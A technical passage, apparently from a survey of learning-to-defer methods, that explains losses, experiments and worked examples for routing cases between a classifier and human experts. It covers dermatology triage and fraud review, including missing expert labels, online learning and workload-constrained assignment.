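| Specialist only | 0 | 1 | 0 | Raises the specialist's share |
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pulls the shares together |
| Classifier and specialist | 0 | 0 | −1 | Shrinks the generalist's share |
| Everybody | −1 | −1 | −1 | Pushes the shares apart |

The negative weights can leave the loss with no lower limit. When the classifier and the specialist are both right, the loss is the logarithm of the generalist's share, so training can keep lowering it by shrinking a share that is already tiny. The paper's guarantees for three or more options therefore assume that at most one option is right on any case. This doesn't fit a clinic, where most moles are easy and everyone gets them right. Mao and colleagues leave experts with overlapping skills to future work.

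Replacing $-\log q_j$ with $1-q_j$ removes the difficulty. Up to a constant, the loss is then the expected cost of an option drawn at random according to the shares. But this loss has the weak gradients that Montreuil and colleagues found in the corresponding one-stage loss. When the only options are the classifier and one expert, the weights can't be negative and no such assumption is needed.

When the assumption holds and only mistakes are penalized, the log version has a fairly tight bound. If the router class is rich enough and training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible loss, the system error is within $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the best possible, regardless of the number of experts. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, that is 2 percentage points.

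### Realizable consistency

A loss is realizable consistent for a class of routers if, whenever some router in the class makes no errors, every router in the class that minimises the loss makes none either. Ordinary consistency doesn't guarantee this, because it assumes the router can represent any function of the case.

Mao's thesis presents two-stage losses, first published in 2023, that are consistent in the ordinary sense. They weight each option by its own merit, $1-c_j$, instead of by the cost of its alternatives. They are also realizable consistent if every option has a constant cost, but not if the costs depend on which options are correct.

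This can go wrong. Suppose there is one dermatologist, and the router receives a single number $x$ for each case. It computes $ax+b$ and defers to the dermatologist if the result is positive.

| $x$ | Share of cases | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | Classifier only |
| 1 | 5% | Dermatologist only |
| 10 | 90% | Both |

The router $2x-1$ makes no errors. But under the 2023 weighting, both options have weight 1 on the cases at $x=10$, so the loss there is lowest when their shares are equal, which happens when $10a+b$ is zero. Because these cases are so common, training puts $10a+b$ very close to zero. A straight line that crosses zero near 10 has the same sign at 0 and at 1, so the router must get one of the two small groups wrong. At the minimum, it assigns both groups to the classifier and makes errors on 5% of all cases. A router that could bend freely would avoid these errors, which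 is why ordinary consistency does not rule them out for a straight-line router.

The 2025 weighting gives both options weight 0 when both are right. The cases at $x=10$ then have no effect on training, which separates the other two groups perfectly.

The improvement is less clear for three or more options. If a perfect router exists and at most one option is ever right, then exactly one option is right in every case. The two weightings are then identical, with 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. The new theorem for larger pools therefore covers only situations where the older weighting would do equally well, and the real advance is for one classifier and one expert.

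### The 2025 experiments

Mao and colleagues compared the two losses on four image datasets, including Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes. They used three artificial experts. The first was always right on the first 30% of the classes, the second on the next 30% and the third on the remaining 40%. Each was always wrong on all other classes. The table gives system accuracy in percent over five runs.

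| Data | 2023 loss | 2025 loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.92 ± 0.14 | 93.34 ± 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.99 ± 0.19 | 68.70 ± 0.23 |
| SVHN | 96.30 ± 0.06 | 96.47 ± 0.08 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.81 ± 0.17 | 46.62 ± 0.24 |

The gains are between 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points, and Mao and colleagues describe the results only as comparable. Exactly one expert is right on each image, so both losses give the same weights. The gains therefore probably come from some other difference between the methods. The Tiny ImageNet figures are also less impressive than they look, because a router that always chose the third expert would score 40%.

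The paper includes a test in which a perfect linear policy exists, but that test used the one-stage loss. There, the new loss reached nearly 100% accuracy, while the losses from Verma and colleagues and from the 2023 one-stage family did not produce a near-perfect policy.

### When one expert is best on most cases

Suppose the generalist is the best choice for 90% of lesions and each of two specialists for 5%. A router can then make the best choice 90% of the time by always picking the generalist, and it has few records from which to learn when a specialist would be better. Cortes and colleagues call this expert imbalance. It resembles a familiar problem in classification, where a model trained mostly on common classes does badly on rare ones.

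The usual remedies for rare classes are to repeat their records in training or to increase the penalty for errors on them. Cortes and colleagues object that these methods distort the mix of cases in training. The methods also correct for rare labels, but the imbalance here is among experts, and a specialist's best cases may be spread over many labels.

Their own remedy, MILD (Margin-based Imbalanced Learning to Defer), gives each option a separate margin $\rho_k$. If $g_k$ is the router's score for option $k$, the loss term for that option is

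$$\log\sum_{i}\exp\!\Big(\frac{g_i-g_k}{\rho_k}\Big).$$

A record's loss is the sum of these terms, each weighted by the total cost of the alternatives. MILD leaves out the subtraction used in the 2025 loss, so its weights are never negative. If the inputs are of similar size, the theory suggests making each option's margin proportional to the cube root of the number of training cases that favour that option.

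For three experts who are best on 70%, 20% and 10% of cases, the margins, scaled to sum to one, are about 0.46, 0.30 and 0.24. If the right expert's score trails a rival's by 1, and the third expert is ignored, the loss term is 2.29 when the right expert is the most common one and 4.19 when she is the rarest. The same mistake therefore adds almost twice as much to the training loss when it is made on the rarest expert's cases. The most common expert also needs a larger lead over her rivals to reach the same low loss.

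Cortes and colleagues first tested MILD on artificial experts that were always right on 70%, 20% and 10% of the classes. The baseline was the 2023 two-stage loss.

| Data | Error, 2023 loss (%) | Error, MILD (%) | Cases sent to third expert, 2023 loss (%) | Cases sent to third expert, MILD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.20 | 4.03 | 9.51 | 10.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.99 | 22.72 | 4.20 | 6.03 |
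| SVHN | 4.68 | 2.54 | 4.72 | 6.28 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 34.88 | 33.65 | 0.04 | 10.07 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the baseline almost never deferred to the third expert. MILD deferred to her about as often as she was right, but the error fell by only 1.2 points, so it must have sent her many of the wrong images.

MILD also had lower error than the baseline when the experts were networks trained on parts of the data, but not always because the baseline underused the rare expert. On SVHN, the baseline sent 52% of the images to the main expert and 21% to the third expert. MILD sent 77% to the main expert and 5% to the third, and cut the error from 7.5% to 5.8%.

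Another test used three Qwen 2.5 language models of different sizes as the experts on mathematics and history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Judged on errors alone, the largest model was the best choice for 82.2% of the questions. The baseline sent it 99.6% of them, and MILD sent it 83.3%. MILD's error rate was only slightly lower, at 42.5% compared with 43.8% for the baseline, with a standard deviation of 8 points for each. A router can give the smaller models the right number of questions but choose the wrong ones for them.

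The gain was larger with fees of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 for the large, middle and small models. The baseline sent every question to the small model, at an average cost of 0.928. MILD reduced the average cost to 0.813. With equal margins it was 0.884, so the unequal margins account for more than half of the improvement.

The reported gain of 0.115 needs some caution. A correct answer from the large model has a cost of 1.0 and a wrong one from the small model has a cost of 1.1, so the large model lowers the cost by only 0.1 on the 31.2% of questions where it is the best choice. The middle model lowers it by 0.5 on another 12.0%. By this arithmetic, even a perfect router could improve on the small model by only about 0.09. The standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04 could explain the excess, in which case the true gain is smaller than reported.

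Neglecting the specialists can also be optimal. If the photograph contains no information about which lesions suit a specialist, the best router sends them all to the generalist. MILD can help only when the router's input contains that information and ordinary training fails to use it.

### Numerical predictions

The extra-class approach doesn't work for predicting a number, such as the length of a hospital stay, because there is no finite list of labels whose scores could be compared with the experts' scores. *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) instead uses a separate router, with one score for the model and one for each expert. Its two-stage loss again weights each option by the total cost of the alternatives, but the costs are now prediction errors plus fees.

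Suppose the model's prediction is off by 2 days, the first expert's by 1 day and the second's by 3. The squared errors are 4, 1 and 9, so the weights are 10, 13 and 5. With the log loss, the best shares for this record are 0.36, 0.46 and 0.18, and the first expert correctly gets the largest.

On a dataset of aircraft wing noise, the model alone had a mean squared error of 23.35. Two-stage routing without fees reduced it to 18.64 with one expert, 13.33 with two and 8.81 with three. On a dataset of concrete strength, the error fell from 120.20 to 114.73 with one expert, 44.46 with two and 36.75 with three.

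The paper's one-stage version also trains the model, and it subtracts $J-1$ times the model's error from the loss. When the router's actual choice replaces the smooth terms, this subtraction makes the model's error count in full on the cases it keeps and not at all on the cases it defers.

### The dispute over joint training

In joint training, that weighting lets a classifier with limited capacity do better on the cases it will keep by ignoring the rest. But if the dermatologist who usually takes the rest is ill, those cases go back to the classifier, which never had to learn them.

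Suppose half of all lesions are pigmented and a specialist is 95% accurate on the other half. The figures are again invented.

| Classifier | Accuracy on pigmented lesions | Accuracy on other lesions | System with specialist | System without specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| Trained with router | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.925 | 0.65 |

Joint training gains 5 percentage points when the specialist is available and loses 15 when she isn't, so it helps overall only if she is available for more than three quarters of the cases.

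The best evidence for joint training is still Mozannar and Sontag's gains of 6 to 8 points with linear models and with scarce data. The regression experiments of Mao and colleagues provide weaker support. Joint training had the lower error in 14 of 18 comparisons, but each figure averages only three runs and the ranges overlap in all 18.

The theory suggests that this advantage should shrink as models grow. For regression, the same paper proves that the excess error of a two-stage policy is at most the model's excess error plus a term that vanishes as the router's training improves. As noted earlier, separate training is also consistent for classification, and joint training can help only when models or data are limited.

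Joint training can also perform worse than training a router for a fixed model because its loss is harder to minimise. Mao compared the two approaches on abstention, where the system incurs a fixed penalty instead of consulting an expert. The figures are the average loss in percent.

| Data | Two-stage | Best one-stage method |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.94 | 1.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.31 | 3.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.23 | 10.40 |

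The thesis notes that two-stage training can use the ordinary log loss, while the one-stage version of the same method needs a loss known to be hard to optimise. The comparison of the two used a fixed penalty, which, unlike a specialist, has no strong and weak areas for the classifier to complement. It therefore provides little evidence about the main benefit that supporters of joint training expect.

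The evidence that joint training weakens the classifier is more direct. The classifier that Montreuil and colleagues trained with the 2025 one-stage loss did little better than guessing, so that system would be almost useless without its experts. Weak gradients contributed to this result, so specialisation doesn't fully explain it. Mao and colleagues found that, with the same loss, the classifier handled 27% of the images in SVHN, compared with 65% and 79% with two older losses. System accuracy was almost the same, but the system trained with the newer loss depends much more on its experts being available.

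None of these experiments removed experts after training and measured how well the whole system performed. A service can check this before it deploys a jointly trained system by running the classifier on the held-out cases that the router would defer. Two-stage training gives some protection against losing experts because adding the router does not change the classifier's accuracy on any case.

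## Learning with few expert labels and a changing pool

The losses described so far need every expert's answer to every training case. With 10,000 photographs and ten dermatologists, that is 100,000 diagnoses in addition to the true labels. A clinic's archive is more likely to hold one or two opinions per photograph. Staff also join, leave and change, and a router with one score per expert has no score for a newcomer.

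### What a missing answer does to the loss

In the softmax loss, an expert who was wrong contributes no term, so leaving out a missing answer during training counts it as a mistake. If expert $j$ has read a proportion $\pi_j(x)$ of the cases like $x$, the average weight on her term falls from $\alpha_j(x)$ to $\pi_j(x)\alpha_j(x)$. A dermatologist who is right 90% of the time but has read only one photograph in ten looks like someone who is right 9% of the time.

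The one-vs-all loss has a separate term for each expert, so it can omit the terms for experts who did not label a case. It can therefore be trained with one opinion per case, as in the fraud-review work of *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). But the loss then estimates each expert's accuracy only on the cases she happened to read.

### When past cases were not assigned at random

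Suppose a clinic sent most hard lesions to a specialist and most easy ones to a generalist.

| | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Easy cases read | Hard cases read | Accuracy on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.95 | 0.75 | 20 | 80 | 0.79 |
| Generalist | 0.90 | 0.60 | 80 | 20 | 0.84 |

The specialist is better on both kinds of case but has the worse record because the specialist's cases were harder. If the photographs show which lesions are hard, the router can compare the two experts on similar cases and rank them correctly. If a nurse assigned the cases after reading the patients' histories, the photographs may not show why the specialist's cases were harder, and more records of the same kind won't help. If the specialist never read a certain kind of lesion, the router also has no data on how well the specialist reads it.

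A service that knows the probability of each expert being assigned each case can correct for uneven assignment by weighting each answer by one over that probability. If the archive has 100 easy and 100 hard cases, the specialist's easy cases get a weight of 5 and her hard ones 1.25. Her weighted accuracy is then 0.85 and the generalist's is 0.75, which are their true averages over the two kinds of case. However, hospitals rarely record these probabilities.

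### Filling in the missing answers

If a service has true labels for all its cases but only a few answers from an expert, it can train a model to predict how the expert would answer the rest. Mozannar and Sontag tried an early version of this on CIFAR-10H. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023) developed it into a three-step method in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*.

1. Train a network on the true labels of all the images, and use it to turn each image into a list of features.
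2. Train a small model on these features to predict whether the expert's answer is right.
3. Apply this model to every image she has not read. If it predicts that she would be right, record the true label as her answer, and otherwise record a wrong label chosen at random.

Any deferral loss can then use the completed records. The random wrong labels don't harm the softmax and one-vs-all losses, which only use whether an expert was right. But they would cause errors in the training-free selector of Bary and colleagues, which relies on the specific diagnoses an expert confuses.

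The second step also learns from images that the expert has not read. If the model is confident enough in its prediction for a slightly altered copy of such an image, that prediction becomes the training target for a heavily altered copy. This works if an expert does about equally well on similar images. *Semi-supervised Learning to Defer Algorithm for Lung Disease Diagnosis* builds the same assumption into its loss.

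Hemmer and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, with the 100 classes combined into 20 groups and simulated experts who were strong on 60 or 90 of the original classes. With six expert answers per group, or 120 in total, the deferral method of Mozannar and Sontag reached about 99% of the accuracy it had with all 40,000 answers. They also tested it on 2,350 chest X-rays, using a real radiologist's readings for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. With twelve readings, the system reached about 99% of the accuracy it had with all the readings, and it outperformed both the radiologist and the classifier.

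Losing 1% of the accuracy can still matter. If the full system is 90% accurate, the loss is 0.9 percentage points, as large as many of the gains from deferral in earlier sections. The method also reduces only the number of answers needed from the expert, since every training image still needs a true label.

The third step can overstate accuracy because it rounds each predicted probability that the expert is right to a yes or no. Suppose a dermatologist is right on 70% of some kind of lesion and nothing in the photographs shows which ones. The model predicts "right" for every photograph, so she appears 100% accurate in the completed records. The router would then send these cases to her instead of to a classifier that is right 85% of the time. Recording the probability itself would avoid this. These tests could easily hide the problem because the simulated experts were always right on their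 strong classes, where rounding causes no error.

The model's predictions of whether the radiologist's answers were right or wrong scored about 92% on a measure that combines precision and recall. A model that always predicted "right" would score about the same for someone who is right 90% of the time, so the score doesn't show that the model learned which cases she gets wrong.

Hemmer and colleagues also checked whether the invented answers widened accuracy gaps between patient groups. They found no systematic effect, but the gap between age groups grew by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points with all three deferral methods they tried. They drew the labelled cases at random, with equal numbers from each class, so the tests don't cover an archive in which the hardest cases went to one person.

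### Treating missing answers as hidden variables

Imputation fills in missing answers before the router is trained, so any errors in them affect its training. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) instead estimates the missing answers and trains the router together, using expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between computing probabilities for unknown quantities and refitting the models to those probabilities.

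Their model resembles the mixture method described earlier but adds a separate network that predicts each expert's answers. It treats the true label as if it came from one party that the router picked at random, according to the weights. Each round has two steps.

1. In the E-step, compute how likely each missing answer is and how likely each party is to have supplied the label.
2. In the M-step, refit the router, the classifier and the experts' networks to these probabilities and to the recorded answers.

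In a simplified example without the classifier, the router gives the generalist a weight of 0.6 and the specialist 0.4 for a photograph of a melanoma. The specialist answered "melanoma". The generalist's answer is missing, so the calculation uses the probability of 0.70 that her network gives to "melanoma". The joint probability that the label is "melanoma" and came from the generalist is 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42. For the specialist, it is 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Dividing the generalist's share by the total of 0.82 gives an updated probability of 0.42/0.82 = 0.51 that she supplied the label.

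The probability that she would have said "melanoma" rises from 0.70 to (0.42 + 0.4 × 0.70)/0.82 = 0.85. (Nguyen and colleagues approximate this calculation.) It rises because the calculation assumes that the chosen party supplies the true label, which real experts don't always do. Estimates of missing answers are therefore biased towards the true label, most strongly for experts the router already favours, and only the recorded answers counteract this bias.

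Nguyen and colleagues removed 30% to 70% of each expert's answers at random and compared three methods. The naive method lets the router choose only among parties whose answers exist for a training case. The imputation method uses the same semi-supervised technique as Hemmer and colleagues. The Chaoyang dataset has tissue images and the MiceBone dataset has microscope images of mouse bone, both with real people's answers. The figures are system accuracy in percent, averaged over every possible split of the work between the classifier and the experts.

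| Data | Answers missing | Naive | Imputation | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2 simulated experts | none | 75.38 | 75.38 | 75.38 |
| | 30% | 72.80 | 67.39 | 73.33 |
| | 70% | 67.68 | 66.52 | 71.19 |
| Chaoyang, 2 experts | none | 89.49 | 89.49 | 89.49 |
| | 30% | 87.48 | 86.86 | 90.50 |
| | 70% | 87.09 | 86.92 | 88.41 |
| MiceBone, 8 experts | none | 79.58 | 79.58 | 79.58 |
| | 30% | 79.67 | 81.87 | 83.48 |
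| | 70% | 81.31 | 82.55 | 83.10 |

EM has the highest accuracy whenever answers are missing, and on CIFAR-100 its lead over the naive method grows from 0.5 to 3.5 points. Imputation does worse than the naive method on CIFAR-100. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the simulated experts made mistakes at random, so similar images didn't have similar answers. Their version of imputation also predicts an expert's whole answer instead of just whether she is right, which may put it at a disadvantage.

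Oddly, every method did better on MiceBone with missing answers than with complete ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that the annotators' accuracy differed between the training and test images. With complete answers, the naive router favoured the annotator with the best training record, who did less well on the test images. With answers missing, it sometimes made a better choice by luck, so these results are weak evidence of how well any method recovers missing answers.

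The method needs a network for each expert, which takes a lot of computation when there are many experts. Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping similar experts, or using one network that takes a description of the expert as an input. Ramgolam and colleagues take the second approach, using expert profiles both to fill in missing answers and to adapt the router to experts who were not in its training data.

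### Choosing which answers to collect

A service that is still collecting answers can choose which experts to ask. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true labels are known and that each expert's answer costs money. Its method keeps a set of candidate routers and processes the training cases one at a time.

1. Pick one expert at random, with equal chances.
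2. Find how much the remaining candidates disagree in their loss for sending this case to her. The largest difference, between 0 and 1, is the probability of asking.
3. If she is asked, store whether she was right, weighted by one over the probability that this answer would be collected.
4. Drop every candidate whose weighted loss is clearly worse than the best one's.

With three experts and a disagreement of 0.5, the chance of collecting a particular expert's answer is 1/3 × 0.5 = 1/6, so her answer gets a weight of 6. The weighted loss is then correct on average, even though the method deliberately asks about some cases more often than others. The clinic's archive usually can't support this correction, but it is possible here because the service sets the probabilities itself.

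The theoretical bound on the number of questions grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases if some candidate has a surrogate loss of zero. Otherwise, the bound also includes a term proportional to the number of cases. The zero-loss condition is hard to meet because the log loss stays above zero whenever two experts are both right.

DeSalvo and colleagues tested the method on ten public datasets, with one simulated expert per class who was always right on that class and guessed on the others. The method matched the accuracy of training on all the experts' answers while collecting 35% to 40% of them on the two-class datasets and less than 30% on the rest. Much of the reduction comes from asking at most one expert per case, which by itself limits the share to 50% with two experts and 4% with 26. They compared the method only with asking every expert about every case, so the results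 don't separate the benefit of choosing which cases to ask about from the benefit of asking one random expert about each case.

### What twenty answers reveal

Suppose two dermatologists have each diagnosed 20 lesions of the same kind. Dermatologist A was right on 16 and dermatologist B on 14. Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, describe such records with a Beta distribution, which gives a probability to every possible accuracy between 0 and 1. If all accuracies are equally likely at first, then after $t$ right answers out of $n$ the distribution is

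$$\text{Beta}(1+t,\ 1+n-t),\qquad\text{with mean}\quad \frac{1+t}{2+n}.$$

| | Right answers | Mean estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist A | 16 of 20 | 0.77 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Dermatologist B | 14 of 20 | 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.85 |

The ranges overlap heavily, and the probability that A is better is only about 76%. A should still get the next case if their fees are equal. On average, choosing A loses about 2 percentage points of accuracy compared with knowing who is better. The service would need about 150 answers from each expert to make a true gap between 80% and 70% twice its standard error.

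The uncertainty can also change the comparison with the classifier. Suppose the classifier is right on 75% of these lesions and each consultation carries a penalty of 0.03. A's raw record gives 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77, so the case would go to her. The mean estimate gives 0.77 − 0.03 = 0.74, so the classifier should keep the case.

Prior knowledge enters the formula as if it were earlier answers, replacing the uniform starting point. If B's qualifications count as ten past cases with nine right, B's estimate becomes 23/30, or 0.77, the same as A's. This helps only if the qualifications predict accuracy on such lesions.

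### Routing to someone the system has never seen

*Learning to Defer to a Population* describes a router that can handle a new expert without retraining. As an extra input, the router takes a small sample of the expert's answers, along with the images and their true labels. Training on samples from many experts teaches it to predict an expert's accuracy on other cases. A new dermatologist, for example, could provide her sample by diagnosing a few dozen archived lesions before her first shift.

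The simplest version encodes each past answer as a list of numbers and averages the lists. An average can hide a narrow skill, so another version uses attention, which gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one. For a lesion without pigment, the newcomer's answers on similar lesions count most, even if her overall record is poor.

The paper's first test shows the problem with training a router on an average expert. Three simulated experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, averaging 59%. In one group of cases, the true label was a coin toss that the classifier couldn't predict. A router trained on the average expert behaved the same way whichever experts were available. The adaptive router sent all the coin-toss cases to the best expert and never deferred to the worst.

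The experiments used ordinary images, traffic signs and skin lesions, with samples of 50 to 140 answers. The researchers trained the router on ten simulated experts and tested it on five of them and five new ones. The router's advantage over the average-expert router was largest when the experts had different specialties and shrank as they became more alike. Adding attention helped further when the experts' skills followed finer categories than the labels.

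The router compares the classifier with one available expert at a time. For a pool, a service could compute a score for each person on duty and pick the highest, since all the scores are on the same scale. The samples would need to be comparable, because the earlier selection problem would return if one person's sample came from a week of unusually hard cases.

This approach assumes that new experts resemble those used in training, perhaps because they had similar education. Strong and colleagues tried to relax that assumption. Their router receives the mean and variance of the Beta distribution for each diagnosis instead of a learned profile, and it learns how to compare these figures with the classifier's confidence. It can therefore handle a specialist in a diagnosis that nobody specialised in during training. It also needs no expert answers on the main training images.

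On four medical image datasets, Strong and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 28% over earlier methods for experts unlike those seen in training. But their description of an expert does not capture how that expert's skill varies among cases with the same diagnosis, and neither does the selector of Bary and colleagues.

### Learning while the system is in use

Even a careful sample becomes outdated as people tire or gain experience. A service could use only each person's latest answers, but with 20 answers per person, a drop like the 11 points seen among radiologists over one morning would be hard to detect.

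Online learning updates the router after every case, but the service usually sees a result only for the party it chose. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a pool of experts that changes from case to case.

1. It receives a case and the list of available experts.
2. It computes a score for every label and every available expert, using a linear model.
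3. It usually takes the option with the highest score, but with a small probability it picks any available option at random.
4. It learns whether the chosen option was right, and updates the model with this result weighted by one over the probability of the choice.

The random choices keep the system from permanently ignoring an expert who had a bad start or who has since improved. In the main version of the theory, the probability of a random choice falls from 50% at the start to 10% at round 1,000 and 1% at round one million.

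### Regret and what the guarantee promises

Researchers judge such systems by their regret, which is the system's total expected loss minus that of the best single policy in a given class, chosen with hindsight. Over $T$ cases, it is

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[\ell_t(\text{system})]-\min_{r}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[\ell_t(r)],$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss on case $t$ and $r$ ranges over the policies in the class. If the system makes 1,700 errors in 10,000 cases and the best fixed policy would have made 1,500, the regret is 200, or 0.02 per case.

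Dang and colleagues prove that their system's expected regret over $T$ cases grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The bound on regret per case therefore shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, so a thousand times as many cases reduce it to a tenth. The bound also grows with the number of labels and experts. With three of each, and all the other constants set to one, it exceeds one error per case until about 3,900 cases have passed, so it provides no useful guarantee for a clinic's first few months.

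Low regret doesn't imply high accuracy, because regret is measured against a fixed policy. Suppose expert A is 90% accurate in the first half of the year and 50% in the second, and expert B is the reverse. Always choosing the same expert gives 70%. A system that also scores 70% has no regret against those two policies, although switching at midyear would give 90%. A fixed policy can make the switch only if its input includes the date or some other sign of the change. The proof also assumes that one linear model can reach the lowest possible surrogate loss on every case, so the input has to reveal any drift that matters.

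The paper gives a faster rate, $\sqrt{T}$, for situations where one option accounts for nearly all of the total score. This total is the sum of the labels' probabilities, which is one, plus each expert's accuracy minus her costs. No expert can account for more than half of it, so only a label can meet the condition. Over 10,000 cases, a label meets it only if every available expert is right on at most about 1% of each kind of case. The faster rate therefore applies only when nobody would defer.

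In their main experiment, Dang and colleagues used 100,000 news articles on four topics and three simulated experts. Each expert knew two topics and guessed on the others, and their topics and availability changed over time. The system learned to choose experts who were accurate on the articles it sent them, and its overall accuracy rose. The experiment used a different update rule from the one in the proof and made more random choices, about 6,100 by the schedule in the paper, including for half of the first 400 articles.

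Choosing at random would be hard to defend in a clinic because the options include the labels themselves, so the system would sometimes return a random diagnosis. Choosing at random only among qualified dermatologists would be safer, but the proof doesn't cover that version.

The required feedback is another obstacle. Dang and colleagues assume that the service learns whether the classifier was right even when no person checked its answer. The cautious method of Saketos and colleagues doesn't need this feedback. They measure its regret against the best policy that knows the model's accuracy at each confidence level and faces the same queue. In the worst case, this regret grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, and they prove that no method can do much better. But they assume that experts are always right, so the system has nothing to learn about them. In a clinic, experts make mistakes and many of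 the cases the classifier keeps have no observed result, so neither guarantee applies.

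## Assigning cases under costs and workload limits

The optimal rule decides each case independently of the others. If one dermatologist is more accurate than her colleagues and the classifier on every kind of lesion, the rule sends her every photograph on which her advantage exceeds her fee, which on a busy day could be far more than she can read. A service with limited staff has to choose which cases to send her, and that choice depends on the other cases and on who else is free.

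### Two cases and two experts

Suppose two photographs arrive, and experts A and B have time for one each. Both are more accurate than the classifier.

| | Expert A | Expert B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Second case | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

If the service handles the cases in order of arrival, the first goes to A. A then has no capacity left, so the second goes to B, and the expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Joint assignment gives the first case to B and the second to A, which raises the expected number to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. It does better because B is almost as accurate as A on the first case but much less accurate on the second.

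A price on A's time leads to the same assignment. With a price of 0.10, A's value on the first case is 0.85, which is below B's 0.90, while on the second it is 0.80, well above B's 0.60. Any price between 0.05 and 0.30 would work. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that such prices exist in general. If each expert must take a fixed share of the cases in the long run, the best policy sends each case to the expert with the highest value of

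$$\alpha_j(x)-\lambda_j,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the shadow price of expert $j$'s time, set so that everyone ends up with the right share. The classifier can be one of the "experts" in this calculation.

### Prices, penalties and hard limits

The losses of Mao and colleagues include fees of the same form, but the service sets them before training. A fixed fee makes the router use an expert less on average but doesn't cap her workload. At the price of 0.10, two cases like the second one would both go to A, who can take only one. On a day when A had time for both of the original cases, the router would still send the first to B at that price and lose 0.05.

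Another option is to penalise uneven workloads during training. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeferredSeg*, do this for medical image segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or tumour by labelling every pixel. Their router can send each pixel to the model or to one of several experts, and it may come to rely on one expert and ignore the others. If $\rho_j$ is expert $j$'s average routing probability over a batch of images, and $l_j$ and $u_j$ are the lowest and highest values the designer wants, the penalty is

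$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[\max(\rho_j-u_j,0)+\max(l_j-\rho_j,0)\big].$$

If each expert's share of the pixels is meant to stay between 5% and 35%, an expert with 45% adds 0.10 to the penalty and one with 3% adds 0.02. On prostate scans with three simulated experts, the penalty raised the overlap between predicted and true outlines from 95.4% to 96.6%, though the standard deviations were about 1.5 points.

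The workloads were still uneven. The three experts received 0.8%, 8.3% and 1.2% of the pixels on the prostate scans. On one set of liver scans, the first expert received 1.45% and the other two almost nothing, although the lower bound was 5% for each. The penalty is one of several terms in the loss, so a violation can remain after training if it improves the other terms enough. The share of pixels is also a rough measure of work, because a radiologist has to open and study the scan however few pixels she corrects.

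The EM method of Nguyen and colleagues can also control workloads, again during training. None of these methods adapts when experts call in sick. To handle absences, the service has to apply the workload limits when it assigns cases.

### DeCCaF

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* describes DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework) and applies it to fraud review at a bank. An alert model first flags suspicious applications for new accounts, and DeCCaF then divides these alerts between a classifier and a team of analysts. DeCCaF has three parts.

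1. A classifier estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent.
2. An expertise model estimates the probability that a particular analyst would be right about it. One model covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input.
3. A solver takes a batch of alerts, such as one day's, and chooses all the assignments together.

The expertise model needs only one analyst's opinion per application. Separate models for each analyst, as in one-vs-all training, would each be trained on only a fraction of the records. A single model can use the whole team's records to learn which applications are hard, and its estimates can still differ between analysts because it takes the analyst's identity as an input.

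For the solver, let $\hat p_{ij}$ be the estimated probability that option $j$ is right on case $i$, with the classifier as option 0. Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if case $i$ goes to option $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $H_j$ be the number of cases that analyst $j$ can take in this batch. The solver finds

$$\max_z \sum_{i}\sum_{j=0}^{J}\hat p_{ij}\,z_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{j=0}^{J}z_{ij}=1\ \text{ for each case},\qquad \sum_i z_{ij}=H_j\ \text{ for each analyst}.$$

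A change in the roster changes only the numbers $H_j$, so it requires no retraining. The constraint as written gives every analyst exactly her quota, even if the classifier would do better on some of those cases. Replacing "equals" with "at most" makes the quota a maximum. The paper uses a general-purpose constraint solver and reports no significant improvement from running it for more than 60 seconds. With only these two kinds of condition, assigning the cases is the classical transportation problem, which ordinary linear programming also solves.

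### Missed fraud and false alarms

A bank loses more from opening an account for a fraudster than from turning away an honest customer. DeCCaF sets the cost of a missed fraud at 1 and the cost of a false alarm at a smaller number $w$. In the main setting $w$ is 0.057, so one missed fraud counts as much as about 17.5 false alarms.

During training, each record's loss is multiplied by the cost of getting that record wrong. Both models then learn as if frauds were much more common than they are. An application with a 10% probability of fraud gets a weighted probability of

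$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.90\times 0.057}=0.66,$$

so the classifier rejects it, even though the applicant is probably honest. The expertise model is weighted in the same way, and an analyst who catches most frauds scores well even if she raises many false alarms.

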